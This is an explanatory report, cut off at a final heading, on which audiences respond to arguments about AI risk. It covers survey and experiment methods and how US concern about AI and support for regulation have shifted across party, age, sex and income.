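# Which Audiences Are Receptive to Arguments About AI Risk: Political Orientation, Economic Literacy and Views of Big Tech

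## What does it mean for an audience to be receptive to arguments about AI risk?

Researchers have surveyed the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. Much of this work records what people already think. Other studies test whether an argument about the dangers of AI changes people's minds, and whether it changes some people's minds more than others'. Campaigners and policymakers would like to know, for instance, whether a warning works better on conservatives or on liberals, or on people who already distrust large technology companies.

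"AI risk" covers any serious harm from AI. Some harms are close to daily life, such as lost jobs, harm to children and loss of privacy. Misuse is the use of AI for harmful ends, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. There is no standard way to classify these risks. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, sorts them into current, emerging and future problems. The kind of risk matters because someone can fear losing their job to AI and still find the idea of extinction absurd. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities studied Americans who rejected a statement about extinction.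 Some of those who thought AI would never wipe out humanity still agreed that it might pose other risks.

### Worry, persuasion, policy and action

Suppose a retired teacher tells a pollster that AI worries her a great deal. Her answer counts towards baseline concern, which is how worried a group is before it hears any argument. It doesn't show whether another argument would change her view, since she may already have heard the main ones. She may also oppose a new AI regulator because she expects the government to run it badly. She may rank AI far below the price of food and never write to a politician about it.

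There are four outcomes to distinguish: baseline concern, change after an argument, support for a policy, and the importance people give the issue (its salience) together with what they do about it. An audience is receptive if an argument moves it towards greater concern, policy support or action, so an audience that is already worried is not necessarily receptive.

Good surveys ask about these things separately. Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one seven-point scale to rate whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, and another to rate whether it requires regulation. A person can score high on one measure and low on another. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who took an interest in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of European Union rules, but their interest did not lead directly to support for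 regulation. Support depended largely on whether they thought the existing rules went far enough.

People can also be concerned about AI risk without it being salient to them. Among the Americans who disagreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, many told Rethink Priorities that other threats were more imminent. There is least evidence about action. Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions in public opinion studies of AI were about what people know or believe, and only 7% were about behaviour. They warn that attitudes do not translate directly into action.

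### Measuring the effect of an argument

To learn whether an argument persuades people, researchers show it to a random half of their participants and then ask everyone the same question. Because the split is random, the two halves should otherwise be alike, on average. The treatment effect is the mean answer of the people who saw the argument minus the mean answer of those who did not, the control group. An audience's receptiveness is the treatment effect within that audience.

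Here is an invented example. The percentages are the shares who call themselves concerned about AI.

| | Control group | Saw the message | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 63% | +3 points |
| Group B | 45% | 53% | +8 points |

Group B is more receptive, even though Group A is more worried both with and without the message. An ordinary poll provides only the first column, so someone who used it to decide whom to persuade would take the message to the wrong group.

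The political scientist Alexander Coppock represents each group as a line on a graph, where the height is the group's starting opinion and the slope is its response to information. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), he argues from many randomised experiments that the heights differ greatly between groups of Americans but the slopes are similar. In one experiment, participants read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax, and then rated the idea from 1 to 7. In a sample from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, Republicans started more than a point higher than Democrats. The article increased support for the tax in both parties, by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats.

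Coppock counts this as parallel movement because no group moved against the argument on average, though a campaigner with a limited budget might care that one party moved twice as far as the other. Still, the wider pattern makes it sensible to assume that an argument about AI will move most groups in the same direction, by modest amounts, unless there is good evidence otherwise. Coppock puts the typical effect of an article or video at around five percentage points, with a third to a half of it left after ten days. He excludes messages about which party supports what from the parallel pattern, since these can push the two parties in opposite directions.

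Without a control group, a study can't separate the effect of an argument from other causes of a change in views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk based on a book that argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The talk may well have caused the rise, but the audience had chosen to come, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

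People also change their answers for no good reason. In AI Impacts' informal survey *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after reading one short argument. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. In an earlier round with only 40 people, counterarguments appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. A treatment effect is specific to a particular text and setting, and it may disappear when readers also see counterarguments.

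High initial agreement can also limit how much change a survey can detect. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement could rise by at most seven points. It rose to 96% afterwards.

### Why claims about subgroups are fragile

Most claims about who is receptive compare a message's effects on two groups, and estimating the difference between those effects (the "interaction") takes far more people than an ordinary poll. The statistician Andrew Gelman sets out the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

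Let σ be the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. It is about 0.5 for a yes-or-no question with answers split near 50%. The standard error of the treatment effect, or the typical size of its chance error, is 2σ/√N, where N is the number of participants. With these numbers, it is about 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, which is about 6 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of their estimates would fall within that margin of the true effect.

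Finding the difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample takes four averages instead of two, each based on 250 people instead of 500. The standard error doubles to 4σ/√N, and the margin of error grows to about 12 points.

| Quantity, with 1,000 participants | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Share of all participants who are concerned | about 3 points |
| Effect of the message on everyone | about 6 points |
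| Effect within one of two equal groups | about 9 points |
| Difference between the two groups' effects | about 12 points |

Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the researchers would need four times as many people, or 4,000, to bring the margin on the difference back down to 6 points.

Groups A and B differ in receptiveness by 5 points, so an experiment with 1,000 people could easily miss the difference or get its direction wrong. It would need roughly 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment on AI close to that size, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. But if a sample that large were split equally among three countries, with one message group and one control group in each, the margin of error on the difference in receptiveness between two equal-sized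 groups within a single country would still be about 6 points.

The "16 times" in Gelman's title also assumes that groups usually differ by less than the message's average effect. If a message moves one group by 15 points and another by 25, the average effect is 20 and the difference is 10. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself, and detecting one half as large takes four times as many people again, which makes 16. If the effects are 10 and 30, the factor is only four, and if the message works on one group alone, detecting the difference doesn't require a larger sample. For groups A and B, with an average effect of 5.5 points and a difference of 5, the factor is about four.

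Small studies also produce exaggerated estimates. In an earlier post under the same title (2018), Gelman considers a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, where the difference between groups is half as large as that effect. The study has a 10% chance of detecting the difference, and when it does, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size. A striking result about one party's voters, if it comes from a sample of ordinary size, is therefore quite likely to be smaller when someone repeats the test.

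A common mistake in reading such results is to claim a group difference because the effect is statistically significant in one group and not in the other. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives this as one reason why so many studies of group differences appear to succeed. In Coppock's flat-tax experiment, for example, the article moved Republicans among the policy professionals by 0.52 points (standard error 0.25), which is statistically significant, and Democrats by 0.29 points (standard error 0.20), which is not. These results don't show that the article persuaded only Republicans, because the difference between the two effects is 0.23 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6, and so can't be distinguished from zero.

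The subgroups in AI research can be much smaller than that. At the Harvard talk, the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while the 10 self-described experts lowered theirs by 4. Only two of the experts changed their answer.

### What each method can show

Opinion polls measure baseline concern and stated support for policies, and a series of polls with the same wording can track both over time. Polls cannot show what caused an opinion or what would change it, but a randomised experiment can test whether a particular message changes people's opinions. These experiments usually pay people to read the message and measure the change minutes later, so the effect is probably larger than it would be in ordinary life.

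In a MaxDiff test, participants see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. They repeat this with other sets until the researchers can rank all the messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes how the Seismic Foundation used this method to compare AI warnings in a study of 1,063 people. MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would let them call every message important. But the ranking is only relative, so if all the messages are weak, even the top-ranked one may persuade nobody.

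It also records what people think of a message, which may differ from what the message does to them. Among the eleven arguments it tested, AI Impacts included a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, presented as a threat to humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe. Professional judgement is no substitute for an experiment either. In a study that Yale University described in *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), campaign professionals did no better than laypeople at guessing which of 172 political messages would work.

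In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. One AI law might create a national regulator with large fines, and the other an international body with no fines. From many such choices, researchers can work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. This is useful for designing a policy, but if people can't reject both proposals, even someone who wants no AI law has to choose one.

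Participants in a dial test turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, and a discussion usually follows. Engagious ran such sessions in summer 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. A dial test can show the exact phrase at which an audience's reaction turns negative, and the discussion can show why. Without a control group, a dial test cannot measure a treatment effect, and the groups are usually too small to represent all conservatives or all liberals.

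### Sources of error in the surveys themselves

Many surveys use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer questions online, often for small payments. In a probability sample, by contrast, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of 112 AI opinion studies used probability samples, while 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments to make them resemble the population.

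This matters more for baseline concern than for treatment effects. People who spend a lot of time online may well feel differently about AI from people who don't, so a panel full of them could give a wrong estimate of how worried the country is. An experiment compares panel members with one another, so much of that error cancels out. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) re-examined 27 experiments run on nationally representative samples and then repeated on Mechanical Turk. Earlier comparisons had found that the average effects in the two kinds of sample matched closely.

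Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. It inflates support on any question of the form "do you agree that AI requires regulation?" Asking people to choose between two opposed statements reduces it. In the best-known item in the field, people agree or disagree with a single statement, published in 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed. Kestin and Soares cite two other surveys with the same wording, in which 70% of American voters agreed but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Because the results for one statement vary this much, no single figure should be treated as the public's view.

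People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. The polling company Ipsos once asked about a politician it had made up, and 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about them. A "don't know" option lets such people avoid stating an opinion, but Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of AI survey questions offered one.

The interests of whoever pays for or runs a survey can also affect what gets reported. Soares gave the Harvard talk, co-wrote the study of it, and was president of an institute that warns of extinction from AI. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the paper is open about its limits. But sponsors can choose the wording, hold back results they dislike, or publicise only the part of a result that suits them. Dreksler and colleagues give an example from a British government survey, in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits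 and 14% thought the opposite. A press release could truthfully say that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, and leave out the 43% who thought the risks and benefits were equal.

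## Are people on the left or the right more worried about AI?

In the United States, Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but this reversed between 2023 and 2026. The clearest record comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation that has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

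| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | −13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | +7 |

The Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole sample. If each party makes up about half of the sample, the margin on the difference between the parties is about 3.6 points. So the seven-point gap in 2026 is probably real, while the one-point gap in 2025 could easily be chance. The 2021 figures are slightly less comparable with the rest, because Pew asked that year about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). But the 2021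 wording can't explain why the parties changed places, because that happened after 2023.

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Coppock found the same kind of parallel movement in his persuasion experiments. But Republicans' concern then fell by ten points while Democrats' rose by ten, so the national figure was 52% both before and after these changes.

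Concern about AI changed most at the ends of the political spectrum. Among liberal Democrats, it rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned barely changed, though, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. Nearly all of the fall in concern was matched by a rise in the share who were "equally concerned and excited", from 31% to 40%. Republicans' expectations about work also barely changed. In 2024, 70% of them expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and in 2026 68% did. The share of Democrats who expected this rose from 58% to 75%, so they overtook Republicans on this question too.

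### Why the gap depends on the question

Other polls from 2026 also find Democrats more worried, but the size of the gap varies. In an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). The Economist and the polling company YouGov asked in September how serious the risks were (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about particular dangers in October (ABC's account, in The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no gap between the parties.

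| What people said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 40% | 24% | 16 |
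| Risks of AI are very serious | Economist/YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| High risk of more economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The polls differ partly because they set different thresholds for counting someone as worried. The Wisconsin figure includes everyone who called AI somewhat, mostly or very risky, so it would include both a mildly uneasy Republican and a frightened Democrat. YouGov's figure includes only people who called the risks very serious, so it would include only the Democrat.

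In a September poll for Politico, described in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of both Harris and Trump voters from 2024 said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk that it would.

Answers to some questions also depend on how people see AI's benefits. In the Wisconsin survey, the parties agreed about risks, but 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats called AI at least somewhat beneficial for society. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so two people with the same fears can give different answers. Views on the pace of development can also depend on perceived benefits. AP-NORC found that most people in both parties thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition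 with countries such as China, which are reasons not to slow down.

The gap also grows when a danger resembles something the parties already argue about. Inequality, for example, has the widest gap in the table. Majorities in both parties told ABC that there was a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, an issue with no obvious partisan divide. In a 2025 poll described in *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI than other threats*, by EPIC at the University of Chicago, 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good to the environment.

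Even on inequality, the partisan split may be recent. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* described "rare bipartisan agreement", with more than four in ten in each party expecting AI to widen the income gap. ABC's poll ten months later found little agreement between the parties, but it asked a different question, so comparing the two polls can't show how much opinion changed.

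Timing probably matters for the pace question too. In early May 2026, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, the figures were 71% and 66%. AP-NORC's gap of about 25 points came after leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and President Donald Trump had opposed one. Some of the difference between the two pollsters' results may come from their methods, since YouGov uses an opt-in panel. Still, by the autumn, people who answered the question were close to saying whether they agreed with Trump.

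Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, and 84% saw it as a threat to American workers. Reuters gave no party split for either result, but 84% is high enough to limit how far the parties could have differed on the threat to workers. If Republicans were 40% of registered voters and everyone who didn't see a threat was a Republican, 60% of Republicans would still have seen one.

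The 62% is also close to the 61% of Americans who thought AI could threaten civilisation in May 2023, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The wording and the population differ, but there is no sign that fear of the worst outcomes grew much in three years, even as the parties swapped positions on AI in general.

### When conservatives were the wary ones

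Before the reversal, researchers were trying to explain why conservatives were more averse to AI. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that conservatives are more sensitive to threat and uncertainty, and so see AI as riskier and trust it less when a mistake could do serious harm. The first three of their five studies tested this explanation, and the last two tested whether arguments could make conservatives more favourable to AI.

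In the first, 400 people on Mechanical Turk read about AI's abilities and dangers. They then rated on 100-point scales how risky it was to rely on AI for medical diagnosis and for driverless cars, and how comfortable they would be doing so. After controlling for age, sex, income and education, being one standard deviation more socially conservative went with being 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI diagnosis and 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars. These effects are small, and conservatism on its own explained between 1% and 4% of the variation in comfort. Once Castelo and Ward also controlled for perceived risk, the link between conservatism and comfort with these two uses was no longer statistically significant, which fits their explanation.

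The second study asked 417 people how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from evaluating jokes to diagnosing diseases. A separate group had rated how much was at stake in each. Conservatives trusted AI slightly less with the high-stakes tasks, by 0.04 standard deviations, and no less with the others. Castelo and Ward treated each person's 27 answers as separate observations in an ordinary regression, which probably makes the effect look more certain than it is.

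The third study is more convincing. It randomly assigned 502 people to judge either a driverless car or a music recommender. Conservatism predicted how risky people found the car (0.27 standard deviations) but not how risky they found the recommender (0.04, indistinguishable from zero).

The last two studies tested whether appealing to values conservatives tend to hold would increase their support for AI in healthcare. In one, 400 people read either that AI would reduce the number of infected and diseased people, an argument from purity, or that it would give people fairer access to care. Conservatives responded about equally to both, though the comparison included only about 54 of them. Liberals were less supportive after the purity argument than after the fairness argument (7.07 against 7.90). The final study, of 200 conservatives, added patriotism and tradition to the purity argument.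 Average support was 6.23 after this text and 6.26 after one based on fairness and care.

Even in 2021, the results did not show that conservatives were more afraid of AI in every sense. Castelo and Ward mostly measured willingness to rely on AI for a particular job. When they asked how risky it was to rely on AI in general, the link with conservatism was only 0.08 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Refusing to ride in a driverless car is different from expecting AI to damage society, and someone who happily uses a chatbot may still fear what its makers will build next.

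In a larger survey from the same year, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) asked 3,524 US adults about their values as well as their politics in May 2021. They measured individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism (support for more equality between groups), general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism (agreement with statements such as that new technologies are more about profits than about improving lives).

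These values explained a good deal of variation that demographics and political orientation did not. A model without them explained about 13% of the variation in whether people thought AI would benefit them personally, and adding them raised this to 27%. Individualists were more supportive of using AI, and techno-sceptics were less so. Egalitarians were also more supportive, which surprised the researchers because egalitarians tend to be suspicious of new technologies. The researchers suggested that people might expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies.

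Conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI, as Castelo and Ward had found, though they were also less keen on government regulation. However, they were more supportive of autonomous weapons and AI that predicts crime, so attitudes already depended heavily on what the AI was for.

### What could explain the change?

Liberals are now the most concerned about AI, whereas in 2021 conservatism went with greater concern. Perceived risk may still reduce trust in AI, as Castelo and Ward argued, but the change counts against an explanation based on temperament. If conservatives worried about AI because they are more sensitive to threats, their concern shouldn't have dropped by 14 points in three years while liberals' rose by 18. The finding about egalitarians also looks doubtful, given how many Democrats now expect AI to increase inequality, though only a new survey that measured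 egalitarianism directly could settle it.

One possible reason is that people now associate "AI" with different things. Castelo and Ward asked about driverless cars and medical diagnosis, where the danger is an accident. By 2026 people were also hearing about lost jobs, data centres and the power of the companies that build AI, and several of these are traditional concerns of the left. On the right, the values in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey lead to opposing views of AI. Conservatives who want everyone left alone to build things will answer differently from conservatives who dislike new technology, and the first group may have become larger or more vocal.

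Another possible explanation is the change of government. In both 2023 and 2024, 46% of Democrats were concerned, and that share then rose by ten points in the two years that included Trump's return to office. People who distrust an administration have more reason to worry about a technology it is supposed to oversee. In a CBS News poll, Democrats doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. Supporters may also have adopted the positions of their party's leaders. But Republicans' concern fell by ten points in total, and four of those points came by the 2024 survey, when Joe Biden was still president, so the change of government can't fully explain the shift.

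Pew compares each party's supporters in one year with its supporters in another, so some of the shift may come from worried Republicans becoming Democrats, or vice versa, rather than from anyone changing their mind about AI. Concern also shifted by age. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Since young adults lean towards the Democrats, the shifts by party and by age probably overlap.

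### Does party predict worry better than age, sex or income?

Often it doesn't. The table compares the gap between the parties with the gap between the youngest and oldest adults in the same polls.

| What people said | Democrats v Republicans | Youngest v oldest |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 56% v 49% | 55% v 59% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (McClain and Park) | 75% v 68% | 73% v 63% |
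| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 63% v 47% | 65% v 53% |

The youngest group is adults under 30 in every row. The oldest is people aged 65 and over in the first two rows and 40 and over in the last.

Age can matter more than the table suggests. On one question about AI's impact in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 53% of adults under 30 gave a negative answer, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was only seven points. But on another question in the same survey, about how AI would affect the way government works, more Democrats expected harm than improvement (37% to 17%), while more Republicans expected improvement than harm (32% to 22%).

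The age gap has also changed direction. In 2021 young people were the least concerned group in Pew's series, at 31%, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found them the most supportive of AI. Now they are often the most negative, although people over 65 remain slightly more concerned about AI in daily life. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, and views worsened particularly among young adults.

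The difference between men and women has been steadier. Women in Castelo and Ward's first study were about ten points less comfortable with AI than men on the 100-point scale, and men in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey saw more benefit in it. In April 2026, 60% of women without a college degree told Fox News they had an unfavourable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents. Worry doesn't rise steadily from right to left, since independents were more likely than Democrats to view AI unfavourably.

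Income makes a similar difference. In the same poll, 54% of voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters and 53% of Republicans. One reason may be that better-off people use AI more. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found that about half of workers earning $100,000 or more used it at least a few times a month. In the Annenberg survey, 46% of non-users gave a negative answer about AI's impact, compared with 34% of heavy users. But heavy use doesn't always go with less worry, because young adults use AI heavily and are among its harshest critics.

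These comparisons each look at one characteristic, so they don't show how much party would matter among people of the same age, sex and income. They also leave out what people expect AI to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that views of AI did not closely follow age or party. People who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. Their fear for jobs may make them more negative about AI in general, or a general dislike of AI may make them expect job losses.

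## Does political orientation predict who wants AI regulated?

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. Democrats usually support it more, but the gap between the parties ranges from zero to more than 20 points, depending mainly on what pollsters ask. Democrats and Republicans are almost equally likely to say that the most powerful AI systems should have an off switch. They differ much more on whether the government has done enough and whether to ban more powerful systems. Evidence from other countries is more limited, but the difference between left and right there seems small.

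### Choosing between safety and innovation

The broadest international evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a conjoint experiment by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. The proposals varied at random in three features:

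- **Purpose:** to protect people's safety or to promote innovation
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms
- **Level:** national or international

Lundgren and Tallberg report marginal means, which measure how often people chose a proposal with a given feature, averaged over all the combinations of the other features. People had to choose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. Proposals for safety had a marginal mean of about 56% and proposals for innovation about 44%, a 12-point preference for safety. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about 3 points.

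The 12-point gap understates how often people sided with safety. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, which pulls both marginal means towards 50%. The overall figure of 56% therefore implies that people chose safety about 61% of the time when the purposes differed. That is a clear preference, though some people probably answered carelessly. Respondents chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, and 39% failed a rather demanding attention check. The random design keeps the order from biasing the result, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

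Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would prefer government rules more strongly than people on the right, but they found only a modest difference. Ideology had little effect on the choice between safety and innovation, and it didn't predict general support for regulation. On a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation, the left scored 0.13 points higher than the right after adjusting for age, education, income and several attitudes, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support.

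Party could still matter in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so an American who favours redistribution but votes Republican because of immigration could count as left-wing. Lundgren and Tallberg also pooled seven countries for this comparison, and a sizeable gap in one country could disappear in the average.

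*Understanding support for AI regulation* estimates, from a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, that 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters supported legal requirements for AI. Voting intention was directly linked to support among people who saw some risk in AI, but among people who saw some opportunity in it, support depended only on what they thought of the European Union's rules.

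Social position made more difference than ideology in the seven-country experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than the other group's, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. If policymakers resemble this group, they may care less about safety than the public does but be more willing to let the government write the rules.

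Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned the elite comparison in advance, and nationality could account for some of the apparent effect of status if many of the elite respondents came from India and China, the countries with the weakest preferences for safety. By national income brackets, 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

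### Are partisan differences "negligible"?

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares American parties directly, using the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. In many of the questions, respondents chose between two approaches. In the three choices below, "standards" would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, and the "ban" would make it illegal to build more powerful AI systems until research had shown them to be safe.

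| More popular option | Alternative | All voters | Democrats for the popular option | Republicans for the popular option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Standards | Ban | 66% to 21% | 64% | 69% |
| Ban | No regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% | 56% |

AIPI also compared eight questions about federal oversight and found that support ranged from 59% to 78%. It describes the differences between the parties as "negligible", and on some of its main questions they do look small. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch, and the parties were also five points apart when choosing between standards and no regulation. AIPI reports that the widest gap in the study was on export controls for AI software and hardware, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favoured.

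But the full results, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), include five policy questions with wider gaps. The widest gap, 17 points, is on the choice between a ban and no regulation. Democrats were 14 points more likely to reject a local data centre without AI rules, and 15 points more likely to reject one with them. They were also 12 points more likely to prefer safety review to helping American companies develop AI quickly, and 12 points more likely to prefer a formal review, like the one for new drugs, to light-touch oversight.

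The sample is also too small to rule out larger gaps where the measured ones are small. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. Allowing for the weighting, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 7 points for the off switch and 9 or 10 for questions that divide people more evenly. The true gap on the off switch could be anywhere from zero to 12 points. The 17-point gap on the ban is too large to attribute to chance.

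Wording even affects which party is keener. AIPI asked about testing or reviewing advanced AI models before release in six ways.

| What voters supported or preferred | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security tests that the government already runs with companies | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| A formal review that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% | −2 |
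| A bill in Congress to require safety tests | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Required review instead of voluntary review | 70% | 62% | +8 |
| Review like that for new drugs instead of light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| Safety review instead of a focus on rapid development | 74% | 62% | +12 |

The gap between the parties shifts by 21 points depending on the question, which is more than chance would usually produce. Republicans were more supportive when the question described something the Trump administration was doing or considering, and Democrats were more supportive when it contrasted review with leaving companies alone. People's answers about AI testing may therefore partly reflect their views of Donald Trump or of regulating business.

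### How far to trust the AI Policy Institute's figures

AIPI recruited its respondents from opt-in panels. It says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so both polls could share the same errors. AIPI's younger respondents may also be unusual. AIPI found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the Pew Research Center's survey from the same month, the youngest and oldest adults were only four points apart. Pew used different wording and surveyed all adults, not just voters, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

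The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) also has a stake in the subject. Its *New Polling* describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need" in AI policy, which gives AIPI a reason to stress agreement on safety rules. Some of AIPI's wording helps produce that agreement.

Its three most popular items, with 82% to 86% support, were agree-or-disagree statements presented without a counterargument. One combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a call for Congress to address it. AIPI says it presented most policy options alongside the strongest objection. But the question that produced the 78% to 8% result described standards as helping to prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, and mentioned no drawbacks. The result might have been closer if the question had also mentioned that standards could slow the development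 of useful products.

Still, other polls find similarly small gaps on broad rules. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 people drawn at random from a national voter file, in which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. *On Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland Program for Public Consultation, 2026) found that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. In *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 81% of 750 Republican voters said the government should be able to delay an AI system that experts considered a serious cybersecurity or biological threat.

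### Has the government done enough?

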